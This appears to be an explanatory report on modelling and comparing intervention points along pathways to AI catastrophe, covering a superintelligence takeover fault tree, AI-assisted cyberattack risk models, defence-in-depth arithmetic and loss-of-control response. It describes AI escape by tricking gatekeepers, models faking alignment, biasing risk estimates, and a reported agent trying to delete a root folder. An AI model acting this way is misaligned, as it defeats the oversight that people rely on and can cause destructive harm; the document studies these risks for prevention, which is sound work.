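*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for one version of the takeover scenario. In this scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. In a process called takeoff, it produces a series of increasingly intelligent AIs, ending in a superintelligence, which is significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to cause a global catastrophe.

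Near the top of the tree are six conditions joined by an AND gate:

- Takeoff to superintelligence is possible.
- People create a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the superintelligence from acting unsafely.

If any one of these conditions is false, this kind of catastrophe cannot happen. Several are controversial. Some researchers doubt that people could ever build an AI that improves itself to superintelligence. Others have suggested that sufficiently intelligent minds would become cooperative on their own, which would make the fifth condition false. Barrett and Baum cite Nick Bostrom's argument that nobody could deter a superintelligence that already had a decisive advantage.

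The tree divides further below three of these conditions. A seed AI could be a novel design, an emulation of a whole human brain, or something else. Emulation has its own AND gate because it requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into digital form and running the simulation. Containment covers limits on takeoff as well as restrictions on a finished superintelligence. The branch on goals combines three approaches to making goals safe with five ways to fail (making no attempt, theoretical error, faulty implementation, interference by an adversary, and other failures). Each failure can happen before or during takeoff, so this branch has 30 events at the bottom.

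Barrett and Baum attach five interventions to these three branches, and none to the other three conditions:

| Intervention | Where it acts | A difficulty they raise |
|---|---|---|
| Boards that review risky research | Creation of each type of seed AI; projects that use no containment | Boards may misjudge a project or miss a secret one |
| Encouraging safety research | Attempts to make the AI's goals safe | Informal encouragement may lack institutional weight |
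| Enhancing human abilities | Limits on a slow takeoff | The technology may arrive too late, and enhanced people might build unsafe AI |
| Confinement built into the AI | Escape of the superintelligence | It might trick or persuade its gatekeepers |
| Enforcement by other AIs | Escape of the superintelligence | The enforcing AIs must be both willing and able to stop it |

One unusual gate in the tree is labelled "AND/OR?". Developers could try to make an AI's goals safe before launch or during takeoff. If success at either time is enough, catastrophe requires both attempts to fail, so the gate is an AND. If safety requires both attempts to succeed, one failure is enough for catastrophe, so the gate is an OR. Barrett and Baum did not know which was right, so they suggested giving each possibility a probability.

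The choice between an AND gate and an OR gate can greatly change the estimated risk. If two attempts each have an independent 20% chance of failing, the chance of overall failure is 4% with an AND gate and 36% with an OR gate. The text on containment is similarly ambiguous. It joins the two ways containment can fail with "or" in one sentence and "and" in the next. The intended word seems to be "and", since a superintelligence that people had successfully contained would not have a decisive advantage.

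Barrett and Baum acknowledge that their model is limited. They assigned no probabilities, because doing so rigorously would take much more research. They cover only AI that improves itself to superintelligence, and they give examples of interventions rather than a full list. They call the part about goals exploratory and expect it to change. They still think the tree can help people see which early events to monitor and where the main uncertainties are.

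The tree also includes little about background causes. Competition between developers has no node of its own, although Barrett and Baum mention that a race between projects could be a reason to launch a seed AI earlier. A reader looking for places to intervene would find review boards and containment in the tree, but nothing about making the race less intense.

### Estimating the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks

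The research organisation SaferAI published several papers on risk modelling in December 2025. One of them, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), defines risk modelling as scenario building combined with risk estimation, and argues that each needs the other. Analysts who lack a scenario tend to estimate whatever is easiest to measure, such as an AI model's score on a test. A scenario also needs estimates to be of much help to somebody deciding how much to spend on preventing it.

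Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a procedure for combining the two. (This Barrett is Steve Barrett of SaferAI, not the Anthony Barrett of the fault tree.) Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, then applied it to cyberattacks in six steps:

1. They chose the scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack can give 560 possibilities, so they used past incidents and expert advice to select nine.
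2. They divided each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They split the probability of success further, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.
3. They estimated each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. They chose two existing tests of AI hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators of how much an AI model could help.
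5. They estimated how each factor would change for attackers using AI of a given ability.
6. They combined the estimates into a range for the expected damage per year.

The calculation at the heart of each model is simple:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by 20%, the total would rise to about $20.7 million, and an analyst who looked at only one factor would miss most of the increase.

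The probability of success follows the same AND and OR rules as the hospital's fault tree. The method also has a "CHOICE" gate for cases where an attacker must pick one route and give up the others, such as stealing data either over the network or through an insider. A standard way to account for unlisted routes is to add a small extra probability, called a leak. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, so their models may underestimate how often attacks succeed.

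Most of the numbers come from judgement. For the baseline without AI, the researchers used threat reports, past cases and expert review. In one check, they secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities before giving them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three false ones. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one expert and one set of estimates.

To estimate the effect of AI, experts answered questions such as this: if a certain coding task were the hardest that an AI model could solve, how likely is it that a criminal group using the model could develop a particular type of malware? The experts answered alone, discussed their answers and then revised them. Each gave a best guess, a plausible range and a level of confidence in that range. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws values from these ranges and recalculates the damage, producing a distribution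 instead of a single figure.

Experts who know both AI and cybercrime are scarce, and a single risk model can take them up to a month of part-time work. Nine of them estimated the effect of AI in one scenario. For the other scenarios, the researchers had language models play cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. In the scenario both groups estimated, the language models' probabilities mostly agreed with the humans', but their estimates of total risk and of quantities such as the number of attackers were lower.

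The best AI systems at the time of the experiments increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected damage was significantly higher still for a hypothetical AI that could reliably solve every task in the two tests. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, and no single factor explained most of the increase. AI helped most with gaining access to a system, running malicious code, and the final step of disrupting or damaging the target.

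These results are better evidence about the structure of the problem than about its size, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. The method tends to underestimate rare, extreme losses because the experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about the average, not how much individual attacks vary. This is a serious gap for anyone mainly concerned with catastrophe, and the methodology paper recommends modelling extreme risks separately. The method also treats the number of attackers as independent of their chance of success, although an attack that works more often will probably attract more attackers.

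### Models without precise probabilities

The Reactor Safety Study could build on the failure rates of individual parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this approach doesn't carry over to AI. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network in this way. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never considered, and each update can change how it behaves. The paper compares such a system to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

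The adapted method keeps the structure of the older one but requires less precision. Assessors place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, which can each span an order of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. To find the harms, they start from features of the system, such as its capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, and ask what harm each could lead to. They also start from harms to society and trace them back to the features that would make them possible. They put the results in a report card for the system.

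According to the methodology paper by Murray and colleagues, the framework estimates likelihood with a formula that is itself divided into stages:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given the misuse)

Murray and colleagues prefer to estimate each step of an attack separately. Splitting an attack into more steps makes bottlenecks easier to see, but also gives the analyst more chances to leave out a route that a real attacker would take. An expert estimating the chance that a whole break-in succeeds can draw on how often past break-ins succeeded, by any route. If asked for ten smaller probabilities instead, the expert may imagine a different attack for each one, and the combined figure may not describe any real attack.

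Chin uses flowcharts without numbers to trace six kinds of catastrophe from hazard to event to consequence. Two of these, gradual loss of control and geopolitical risk, would be hard to represent in the cyber models. Each flowchart maps possible interventions for one example scenario. Chin uses the term "risk pathway modeling" to signal that the result is a map and not a quantitative model, and warns against calling all such work "threat modeling" because that phrase implies an attacker, and some AI risks have none.

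Much of the value of a risk model may come from building its structure. The hospital can see from its cut sets that both safeguards matter, even without knowing any probabilities. But it could not decide from the structure alone whether to spend its next dollar on the permission settings or the backup.

### Who uses risk models

The US Federal Aviation Administration already limits failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to fewer than one per billion flight hours, as Murray and colleagues note in their methodology paper. The British government's National Risk Register is less precise, placing threats such as pandemics and cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact.

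The leading AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds instead. If a model scores above a certain level on a test of, say, biological knowledge, the developer adds safeguards. The threshold determines when the developer acts, but it doesn't measure the risk or how much the safeguards reduce it. Some developers also write "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A safety case can use a risk model as evidence but can't replace it, because a safety case need not cover every pathway to harm.

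SaferAI hopes that four groups will use its risk models. Defenders could see where AI helps attackers most, and testers could see which new tests would reduce uncertainty most. Developers could use the estimates when deciding whether to release an AI model, and regulators could use them to set limits on expected harm. These are mostly proposed uses, and given the warning about the exact numbers, regulators could not yet base a limit on the estimates.

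*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how developers think about risk in practice. It draws on interviews with 35 developers of AI agents at IBM. Each developer filled in a bow-tie diagram for a risk that their team had tried to reduce. They put the risk in the middle, then added its causes, preventive controls, consequences and protective controls.

The developers were more likely to act on risks to the product and the business, such as threats to the agent's performance, the number of users or a client's needs, and paid less attention to wider effects such as job losses. Their controls included human oversight, limits on access and limits on what the agent could do. Many of these controls worked by making the agent less autonomous, which also made it less useful.

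The hospital example is plausible. In Lee and colleagues' study, one participant's cybersecurity team had flagged an IT agent for "trying to find and delete root folder". Another participant worried that agents could break the rules they were given, so that "the constraints are not really constraints". The researchers also found that developers had no reliable way to assess whether their controls worked. Without one, nobody can say whether a safeguard has a 1% or a 50% chance of failing, so the bow-tie can't include probabilities.

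The study covers one company and commercial products, not catastrophic risks. The researchers asked the participants to draw the bow-ties, so the study does not show how many developers use them in their ordinary work. It suggests that developers left to choose for themselves may model the risks to their product and leave out the risks to everyone else. That is one reason for governments to require risk modelling.

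### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring a risk model by name. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Under Measure 3.3, companies that sign the code agree to carry out "systemic risk modelling". The code, as quoted by Chin, defines this as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk "might materialise". A set of staged scenarios could meet this definition without any probabilities, although the code also asks for risk estimation.

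The code also calls for "state of the art" methods but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, does not define them. A company could reasonably claim that a fault tree, a Bayesian network or a flowchart complies, and a regulator would find it hard to say which was good enough.

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm. In Jackson and colleagues' summary, developers of frontier models must define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and publish their risk assessments and plans for reducing it. A risk is catastrophic if it could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Fifty deaths is far below the ten million that Bostrom and Ćirković had in mind, so an assessment that satisfies the law may reveal little about the risk of global catastrophe. Like the European code, the law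 leaves most details of the method to developers.

### What a workshop of experts found

Jackson and colleagues based their paper partly on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Murray, Papadatos and Wisakanto are co-authors, so the paper's criticisms come partly from people who build these models. The paper focuses on misuse for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and on some kinds of loss of control.

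Experts do not agree on the state of the art in risk modeling, which is the standard that the European code asks companies to meet. They disagree about which kind of diagram suits which risk and how detailed it should be. When the evidence is thin, adding detail can make an estimate look more accurate than it is. Going from five uncertain quantities to ten raises the number of pairs that might be related from ten to forty-five. Most current models assume that the quantities are independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.

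A deeper problem is that nobody can list all of an AI system's failure modes in advance. A reactor has a limited set of parts and a specified job. A general-purpose AI system can attempt almost any task, in settings its developers never tested, and attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. A fault tree contains only the failures that somebody thought to include, so the workshop participants suggested that many current estimates are really lower bounds. That matters less for somebody comparing two safeguards than for somebody trying to show that a system is safe. (Some safety engineers prefer systems-theoretic methods, which look for failures of control instead of chains of events.)

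The risk models are also hard to validate. An insurer can compare a flood model with decades of records, but there are no records of AI catastrophes. Even in cybersecurity, where incidents are common, reports often omit whether the attacker used AI. Language models simulating experts make up for the shortage of human ones, but future systems might recognise that they are helping to estimate the risks of AI and bias their answers.

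Analysts can partly check a risk model by varying one input at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. They can also test single links by experiment, for instance by measuring how much an AI model helps novice hackers complete a task and comparing the result with the figure in the risk model. Such an experiment could show that an estimate is badly wrong, but it cannot confirm the whole pathway.

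The workshop participants expected that the field would need to compare several models of the same risk, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. Disagreements between the models can reveal which assumptions matter most. Two models that give very different figures for annual damage may still rank interventions in the same order, and that ranking is often enough to choose one.

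## How can the stages be compared as points for intervention?

We can compare the stages by how much the same effort at each would lower the chance of catastrophe. On a single pathway, no stage has an advantage just because it comes early or late. The stages begin to differ when a catastrophe can happen in several ways, and they differ more once we count the harm done by intervening by mistake.

### Prevention, response and resilience

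For humanity to go extinct, a catastrophe has to start, grow to a global scale and then reach everyone. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes a "defence layer" at each of these points. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start. Response makes one that has started less likely to become global. Resilience makes a global catastrophe less likely to end in extinction, for example because isolated groups survive and rebuild.

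These layers don't correspond to background, intermediate and triggering causes. Prevention covers all three, because a treaty between governments, a rule about deployment and a filter on malicious requests would all act before any harm has happened. Response and resilience deal with what comes after the trigger.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also classify risks by how they get past each layer, since that suggests how people might stop them. The table gives three of their examples.

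| Example | How it starts | How it becomes global | How it reaches everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered virus | Malice | It cascades from person to person | People carry it with them |
| An asteroid strike causes a long winter | Nature | It is global from the start | It ruins the climate that crops need |
| An AI system learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its objectives | Harm that nobody foresaw | Damage multiplies in one or a few large steps | The system deliberately tries to reach everyone |

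People have many chances to interrupt a cascade such as an epidemic, where an early response can achieve far more than a late one. They have few chances when the damage multiplies in a single step, although blocking that step would prevent most of the harm. An AI system trying to reach everyone could also anticipate the survivors' plans. If the AI example is realistic, response and resilience would be weak against it, and most protection would have to come from prevention. Response and resilience could help much more against the virus.

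### The price of halving a risk

Let *c* be the probability that a particular risk causes a catastrophe by some date. Let *g* be the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, given that it has started, and *e* the probability that everyone dies or humanity never recovers, given that it has become global. The probability of extinction from that risk is then:

p = c × g × e

Suppose *c* is 0.2, *g* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.1. The probability of extinction is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%. Halving any one of the three numbers lowers this probability to 0.5%.

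Subtracting the same amount from each probability, unlike halving each one, reduces the risk of extinction by different proportions. Taking 0.1 away from *c* halves the risk, taking it from *g* cuts the risk by a fifth, and taking it from *e* eliminates the risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend comparing relative changes by asking which of the three probabilities we could halve the most times. A programme that reduces the risk of an incident by ten percentage points may be excellent or mediocre, depending on the starting risk.

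So if the aim is to avoid extinction and there is only one pathway, cost and tractability decide which layer to strengthen. But the layers are not equal if we also care about smaller disasters:

| | Chance of a catastrophe | Chance of a global catastrophe | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| Halve *c* (prevention) | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Halve *g* (response) | 20% | 5% | 0.5% |
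| Halve *e* (resilience) | 20% | 10% | 0.5% |

Better prevention also avoids catastrophes that would have killed many people without causing extinction. Someone who also cares about those deaths should prefer prevention when it costs the same as the alternatives, and may prefer it even when it costs somewhat more.

Halving the probability is often much harder at one stage than at another. A probability close to 100% is usually hard to halve, because that requires a defence that works about half the time where there was almost none before. If a large asteroid causes a catastrophe, it will very probably cause a global one, and nobody can do much about that in the moment. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that in this case we should spend nothing on futile responses and put the money into deflecting asteroids and securing the food supply. The same reasoning may apply to a misaligned AI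 system that reveals itself only after billions of people depend on it.

When every layer has a decent chance of stopping a risk, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending on all of them (defence in depth), because each layer has diminishing returns. Suppose the first halving of the risk costs $10 million through prevention, $20 million through response and $40 million through resilience, and each further halving through the same layer costs twice as much as the last. With $10 million, we should spend it all on prevention and halve the risk once. With $170 million, we could buy six halvings (three through prevention, two through response and one through resilience) and divide the original risk by 64. Spending the same money only on prevention would buy four halvings and divide the risk by 16.

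The advice to spread money across the layers therefore applies only to funders with a lot of it, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge. A small foundation could reasonably put everything into the cheapest layer, as long as someone else is covering the others.

The formula also leaves out how work on one layer affects another. In a pandemic, travel restrictions might improve the response by slowing the spread, but weaken resilience by delaying research on a treatment. And the formula applies to only one risk at a time, so we can't use it to decide how to divide money between risks such as engineered viruses and AI takeover.

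### When there is more than one route

Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent that can send commands to the grid. There is a 10% chance that the agent will send a disastrous command by mistake this year, and a 4% chance that a hacker will make it send one. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that both never happen in the same year. The last barrier is a separate controller that should refuse any such command, and it fails one time in ten. The chance of a blackout is:

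(0.10 + 0.04) × 0.1 = 0.014

The company can afford one improvement. Halving the chance of a mistake by the agent gives a risk of (0.05 + 0.04) × 0.1 = 0.009. Halving the controller's failure rate gives a risk of (0.10 + 0.04) × 0.05 = 0.007. Improving the controller is the better choice if the two cost the same, because the controller also protects against the hacker.

The last barrier is not always the best place to act. Suppose both routes exist only if the company connects the agent to the live grid before the agent is ready, and there is a 50% chance that this happens. Halving that chance would halve the probability of each route, and the risk of a blackout would again fall to 0.007. Acting here, at the start of the pathway, reduces the risk by exactly as much as the improvement at the end, because both routes pass through both points. A factor that many routes share matters more than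 a factor on one route, at whichever stage it lies.

The comparison changes again if some route bypasses the barrier. If there is also a 1% chance that someone sabotages the equipment directly, without sending a command, the total risk is 0.024, and even a perfect controller would leave 0.01 of it. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore want analysts to look for other routes before making any claim about the overall risk.

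Attackers can also respond to a safeguard by changing routes. A hacker who can't get through to the agent may bribe an employee instead, whereas guarding against one kind of mistake by the agent doesn't turn it into another kind. Estimates of how much a safeguard reduces attacks on one route are therefore likely to overstate how much it reduces attacks overall. This problem doesn't arise with barriers that attackers have to pass on every route.

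### Where shared factors tend to lie

Michael Aird's diagrams for Convergence Analysis suggest that the early stages of different risks often look very different, while the stages after the harm begins look more alike. An asteroid and an engineered virus need completely different kinds of prevention, but refuges where people could survive for years might help after either. Aird also notes the value of acting on a step that many technological risks share, for example by encouraging scientists to think harder about which dangerous findings they publish.

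Aird compares AI with natural disasters and nuclear war as well as with other technologies. Risks from AI have more in common at the start than that wider group does, because competition between developers can contribute to all three of the scenarios described earlier. Among AI risks, then, shared factors often lie at both ends of the pathway, in background causes and in recovery. Factors in the middle tend to be more specific, although some intermediate causes are shared too. For example, better security around a model could prevent theft and also make it harder for the model to escape.

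Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a related idea "underlying risk factors". These are events or conditions that weaken the defences against many risks but would not cause extinction themselves. A regional war, for example, could damage the international cooperation that prevention and response both need. Their example of the mechanism is the deadliest accident in aviation history, the collision of two planes on a runway in Tenerife in 1977. A terrorist attack at another airport had forced planes to divert there, and the resulting congestion removed a safeguard, separate routes for taxiing and take-off, that would have kept the two planes apart.

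Small effects on several layers can combine into a large one, as they did in the cyberattack model. In the earlier example, *c*, *g* and *e* were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. If better relations between governments lowered each of them by a fifth, to 0.16, 0.4 and 0.08, the risk of extinction would fall from 1% to about 0.51%, almost the same as halving just one of the three.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider it an open question whether reducing underlying factors is the best use of the next dollar. The arithmetic shows only that such factors can matter a great deal, not that anyone knows how to change them.

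### When each step can happen in several ways

So far each step has had a single probability, but most steps can come about in more than one way. Take an attacker who needs help from a capable AI model. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the attacker could download a suitable model, a 50% chance of tricking a public chatbot into helping, and a 50% chance of getting a stolen copy. If these chances are independent, the attacker gets help with a probability of:

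1 − (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.9

Suppose governments persuade every developer to stop offering such models for download. This removes the attacker's most likely way of getting help, but the probability that the attacker gets help falls only from 90% to 75%. Lowering it further at this step would require preventing every trick and every theft, which is much harder than persuading developers.

This is a reason to work on many steps at once. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, each with a 90% chance of happening, so the chance of all four is about 66%. Suppose also that each step can happen in more than one way, and that blocking the easiest one to block lowers the step's chance to 75%. Doing this at one step lowers the chance of catastrophe to 55%, and doing it at all four lowers it to 32%. A group choosing where to put its effort might still reject each of the four measures because none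 looks impressive by itself.

The argument for working on many steps depends on some ways of reaching a step being much harder to block than others. If they were all equally easy to block, it would be better to concentrate on one step and block every way of reaching it, because making one step impossible is enough to prevent the catastrophe. Working on many steps also has drawbacks. People have to learn more fields and coordinate with more organisations, and some measures achieve nothing until they reach a certain size. For example, a treaty signed by only one of two rivals may achieve much less than half of what it would if both signed.

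The four steps might also not be independent. If governments refuse to restrict a technology, researchers may well be less willing to stop working on it, perhaps because neither group believes the danger is real. A shared reason like this is another place to intervene, and changing it would affect both steps.

### When one failure disables several barriers

Defence in depth depends on the layers failing at different times. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares two extreme cases in which there are ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing, and a disaster happens only if they all fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of a disaster is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with only one technique.

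Most real cases lie somewhere in between. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), an article about protecting the Large Hadron Collider and its underground experiments, describes the case of two barriers with a common weakness. If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are their independent chances of failing, and *q*cc is the chance that one event defeats both, the chance that they both fail is:

*q*cc + (1 − *q*cc) × *q*₁ × *q*₂

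Suppose two barriers each fail independently one time in a hundred, so both fail together one time in ten thousand. If an event that happens one time in a thousand defeats both at once, the combined failure rate rises to about eleven in ten thousand. Nearly all of that risk comes from the event that defeats both barriers, so improving either one would reduce it very little.

The usual remedy is to make the barriers different from one another. The article on the collider gives the example of a detector's cooling failing, which engineers can notice from the coolant's flow, pressure or temperature. Using different instruments, with different technologies and power supplies, makes it less likely that one fault will disable them all or make them all give false readings.

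Assigning the same task to different people may not make their failures independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a well-known experiment in which the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written by different people from the same specification would fail independently. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, apparently because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult places. A recent replication with 48 programs written by AI coding agents also found substantial shared failure. That study and a related one both found that diversity helped but did not make the failures close to independent. Neither has been peer reviewed yet.

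This matters for plans to have AI systems check one another. The article also reports that as models become more capable, their errors become more alike, and that a model acting as a judge tends to favour models that resemble it. An AI system reviewing another's work may therefore be least useful on the problems where people most need a second opinion.

Dung and Mai compared seven ways of training AI systems to behave safely against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a system learning early on to pretend to be aligned. The three cheapest techniques, which all fit easily into the way companies already train their models, shared almost all of their weaknesses. The two techniques that avoided most of these weaknesses would be expensive, and companies in a race are unlikely to pay for them. Dung and Mai judged which weaknesses apply to which technique by argument, not experiment,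 and they call the results exploratory. But the pattern makes sense, since techniques that rely on the same training process will probably fail when that process does.

A less reliable barrier can be the better one to add if it fails independently of the barrier already in place. Suppose the existing barrier fails 10% of the time. One candidate for a second barrier fails 5% of the time, but only when the existing one fails too. Another fails 20% of the time, independently of the existing one. Adding the more reliable candidate leaves a 5% chance that both barriers fail, while adding the less reliable one leaves a 2% chance.

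### Warning time, reversibility and false alarms

The formulas assume an intervention either works or doesn't. In practice, someone has to decide whether to use it, often with poor information, and may decide wrongly.

Early interventions leave more time to correct mistakes. Governments that negotiate a treaty on AI might have years to notice that its terms are too weak. A developer testing a system before release has weeks or months. Once harm has started, there may be almost no time. Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions.

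For accidents, Gruetzemacher proposes automatic "circuit-breakers" like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. They act without waiting for a committee and are easy to reset. An AI system that is deliberately resisting control would adapt to them, so for that case Gruetzemacher proposes escalating measures, starting with closer monitoring. The most extreme is shutting down power and other critical infrastructure, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent an existential catastrophe.

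These measures have very different costs if the alarm is false. Suppose a real incident happens once in ten years and false alarms happen once a year. Suppose also that stopping some trading costs $10 million per alarm, and shutting down a country's power grid costs $50 billion. For every real incident, false alarms would cost $100 million under the first measure and $500 billion under the second. Officials would probably stop using the grid shutdown after one or two false alarms, so it would be unavailable when they needed it.

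Officials would be more willing to act if a shutdown did less damage. Gruetzemacher argues that secure supplies of food, medicine and power would limit that damage. If so, resilience strengthens the response as well as helping people survive if the response fails, and the product formula leaves out the first of these benefits.

Gruetzemacher also describes resilience as politically tractable, unlike a slowdown in AI development. That is plausible for food reserves and backup power, which are useful in any disaster, but less obvious for some other proposals. For example, manufacturers and their customers may resist hardware that stops autonomous machines from running without authorisation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats incident response and resilience as necessary, especially where prevention is difficult, but that does not establish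 that they are the best use of additional funding.

False alarms also happen at the earlier stages, but they are harder to recognise. If governments restrict a technology that would have been safe, nobody sees the medicines or other products it would have led to. Supporters may even take the absence of a disaster as evidence that the restriction worked.

It also helps to ask whether we can undo an intervention and whether we can undo a failure to intervene. A developer can delay a release by three months and lose only some income, but it can't get the copies back once people have downloaded a dangerous model. It makes sense to intervene on weaker evidence when we could undo the intervention but not the failure to intervene.

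### Applying the criteria to the three stages

The table compares typical measures against background causes, intermediate causes and triggers. Measures against triggers include those that act immediately after the trigger. The entries are judgements, and a particular measure may do better or worse than the typical one in its column.

| Criterion | Background causes (for example, easing competition) | Intermediate causes (for example, tests before deployment) | Triggers (for example, filters and emergency shutdowns) |
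|---|---|---|---|
| Routes covered | Many, including some that nobody has thought of | Those that pass through the system being tested | Few for a filter on one kind of request; more for a last barrier that several routes share |
| Chance of success | Uncertain, because rivals have to cooperate | Moderate, if the tests can find the danger and the developer acts on them | Better for slow and familiar harms than for fast or deliberate ones |
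| Cost | Political effort, and perhaps slower progress | Delay or a less useful product, mostly for the developer | Low for automatic circuit-breakers; extreme for shutting down infrastructure |
| Warning time | Years | Weeks or months | Anything from days to less than a second |
| Reversibility | Agreements take a long time to make and to change | A delay is easy to end, but a public release may be permanent | A circuit-breaker resets quickly; a power grid may not |
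| Harm from a false alarm | Lost benefits that are hard to see | A useful system arrives late | A brief interruption at best, and deaths at worst |
| Could one failure disable several barriers? | Yes, if many rules depend on one agreement | Yes, if several safeguards rely on the same training or tests | Yes, if alarms, communications and backups share a power supply |

Background causes do best on the number of routes and on warning time, but their weak point is the chance of success. Suppose a treaty would halve the risk on every route if it succeeded, while a testing rule would halve the risk only on routes that make up a third of the total risk. If the rule has an 80% chance of working, it lowers the expected risk by about 13%. The treaty would need about a 27% chance of success to match that. Two people who agree on everything else in the table could therefore choose different stages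 if one thinks the treaty has a 10% chance and the other thinks it has a 40% chance.

Intermediate causes usually rank in the middle on each criterion. Tests and deployment rules, which address these causes, are the easiest measures to improve by trial and error, because developers release systems often and can compare the results. The main danger, shown in the last row, is that a developer may have five safeguards that all depend on the same assumption about how training works.

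A last barrier can be very valuable when many routes lead to it and a false alarm does little harm. The separate controller in the electricity company met both conditions. An emergency shutdown of the internet might meet the first but would certainly fail the second.

Costs also fall on different people at different stages. A developer who fixes a fault once may save thousands of hospitals and power companies from each having to guard against it. This favours acting early even when the cost to the developer is high, but the developer may not act because the savings go to others. Chin lists measures for particular scenarios as well as measures that suit a whole class of risks, such as requiring companies to check who their customers are, which could help against many sorts of deliberate misuse. No single hospital has a reason to pay for such a system, even though all of them might benefit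 from it.

The best stage to work on depends partly on who is choosing. A hospital can't ease competition between AI developers, but it can keep offline copies of its records. A government can work on both, and it is better placed than a hospital to see which stage others have neglected. People who have spent years on one stage know its opportunities in detail, so they are often the best judges of what would work there. But they are poor judges of how much it matters compared with the other stages, since they usually chose it because they already thought it was important.

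## What can be gained by acting on background causes?

Of the background causes of AI catastrophe, people most often try to change competition between developers, and they tried harder in 2026 than ever before. Leading companies paused or delayed some of their own work, their chief executives called for slower progress, and several of them signed an accord at the White House. By early December, these efforts had not produced a new law.

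### Looking past the last step

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that talk of misuse and accidents covers only the last step in a causal chain. Policymakers who talk this way reach for measures that act on that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers, bans on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for the people at fault. But the chain is often much longer, so they miss earlier chances to act.

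Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many situations the risk would be almost the same if one person had behaved differently, because other people face the same pressures. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Whittlestone adds that many different people might set off the avalanche, so preventing it by removing the trigger would mean stopping all of them.

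Suppose ten companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, so the chance of at least one disaster is 65%. Making one company perfectly safe lowers it to 61%, while easing the pressure on all ten, so that each has a 5% chance, lowers it to 40%. With only two companies the advantage disappears, because either approach lowers the chance of disaster from 19% to about 10%.

So the argument is strongest when many people could cause the harm, which may not be true of the most advanced AI. Alberto thinks two American companies dominate the frontier (*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter article from autumn 2026). If so, one careful company could make a large difference, unless its rival took its customers and carried on as before.

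Zwetsloot and Dafoe also note that AI can make background conditions more dangerous. Countries with nuclear weapons deter one another partly because each could strike back after an attack. If AI made it easy to find hidden missiles and submarines, a government that wanted only to defend itself might feel it had to strike first in a crisis. The resulting war might not involve any AI systems, and nobody would have misused one.

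Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change incentives through regulation and liability. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the main obstacle is that regulators lack money and expertise. Changing incentives between countries is harder because no authority stands above them. Governments would have to agree on what the problem is and what conduct is unacceptable, and they would need ways to detect and punish violations. In 2019, this difficulty was a reason to start early, while things were still relatively calm.

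### Is "structural" a separate kind of risk?

Whittlestone uses "structural" to describe a way of looking at any risk, but accepts that some risks arise mostly from incentives. In one example, competent companies with good intentions gradually hand decisions to AI systems because they would otherwise fall behind, until the systems control the future. One could define a category of risks like this, though its boundaries would be vague.

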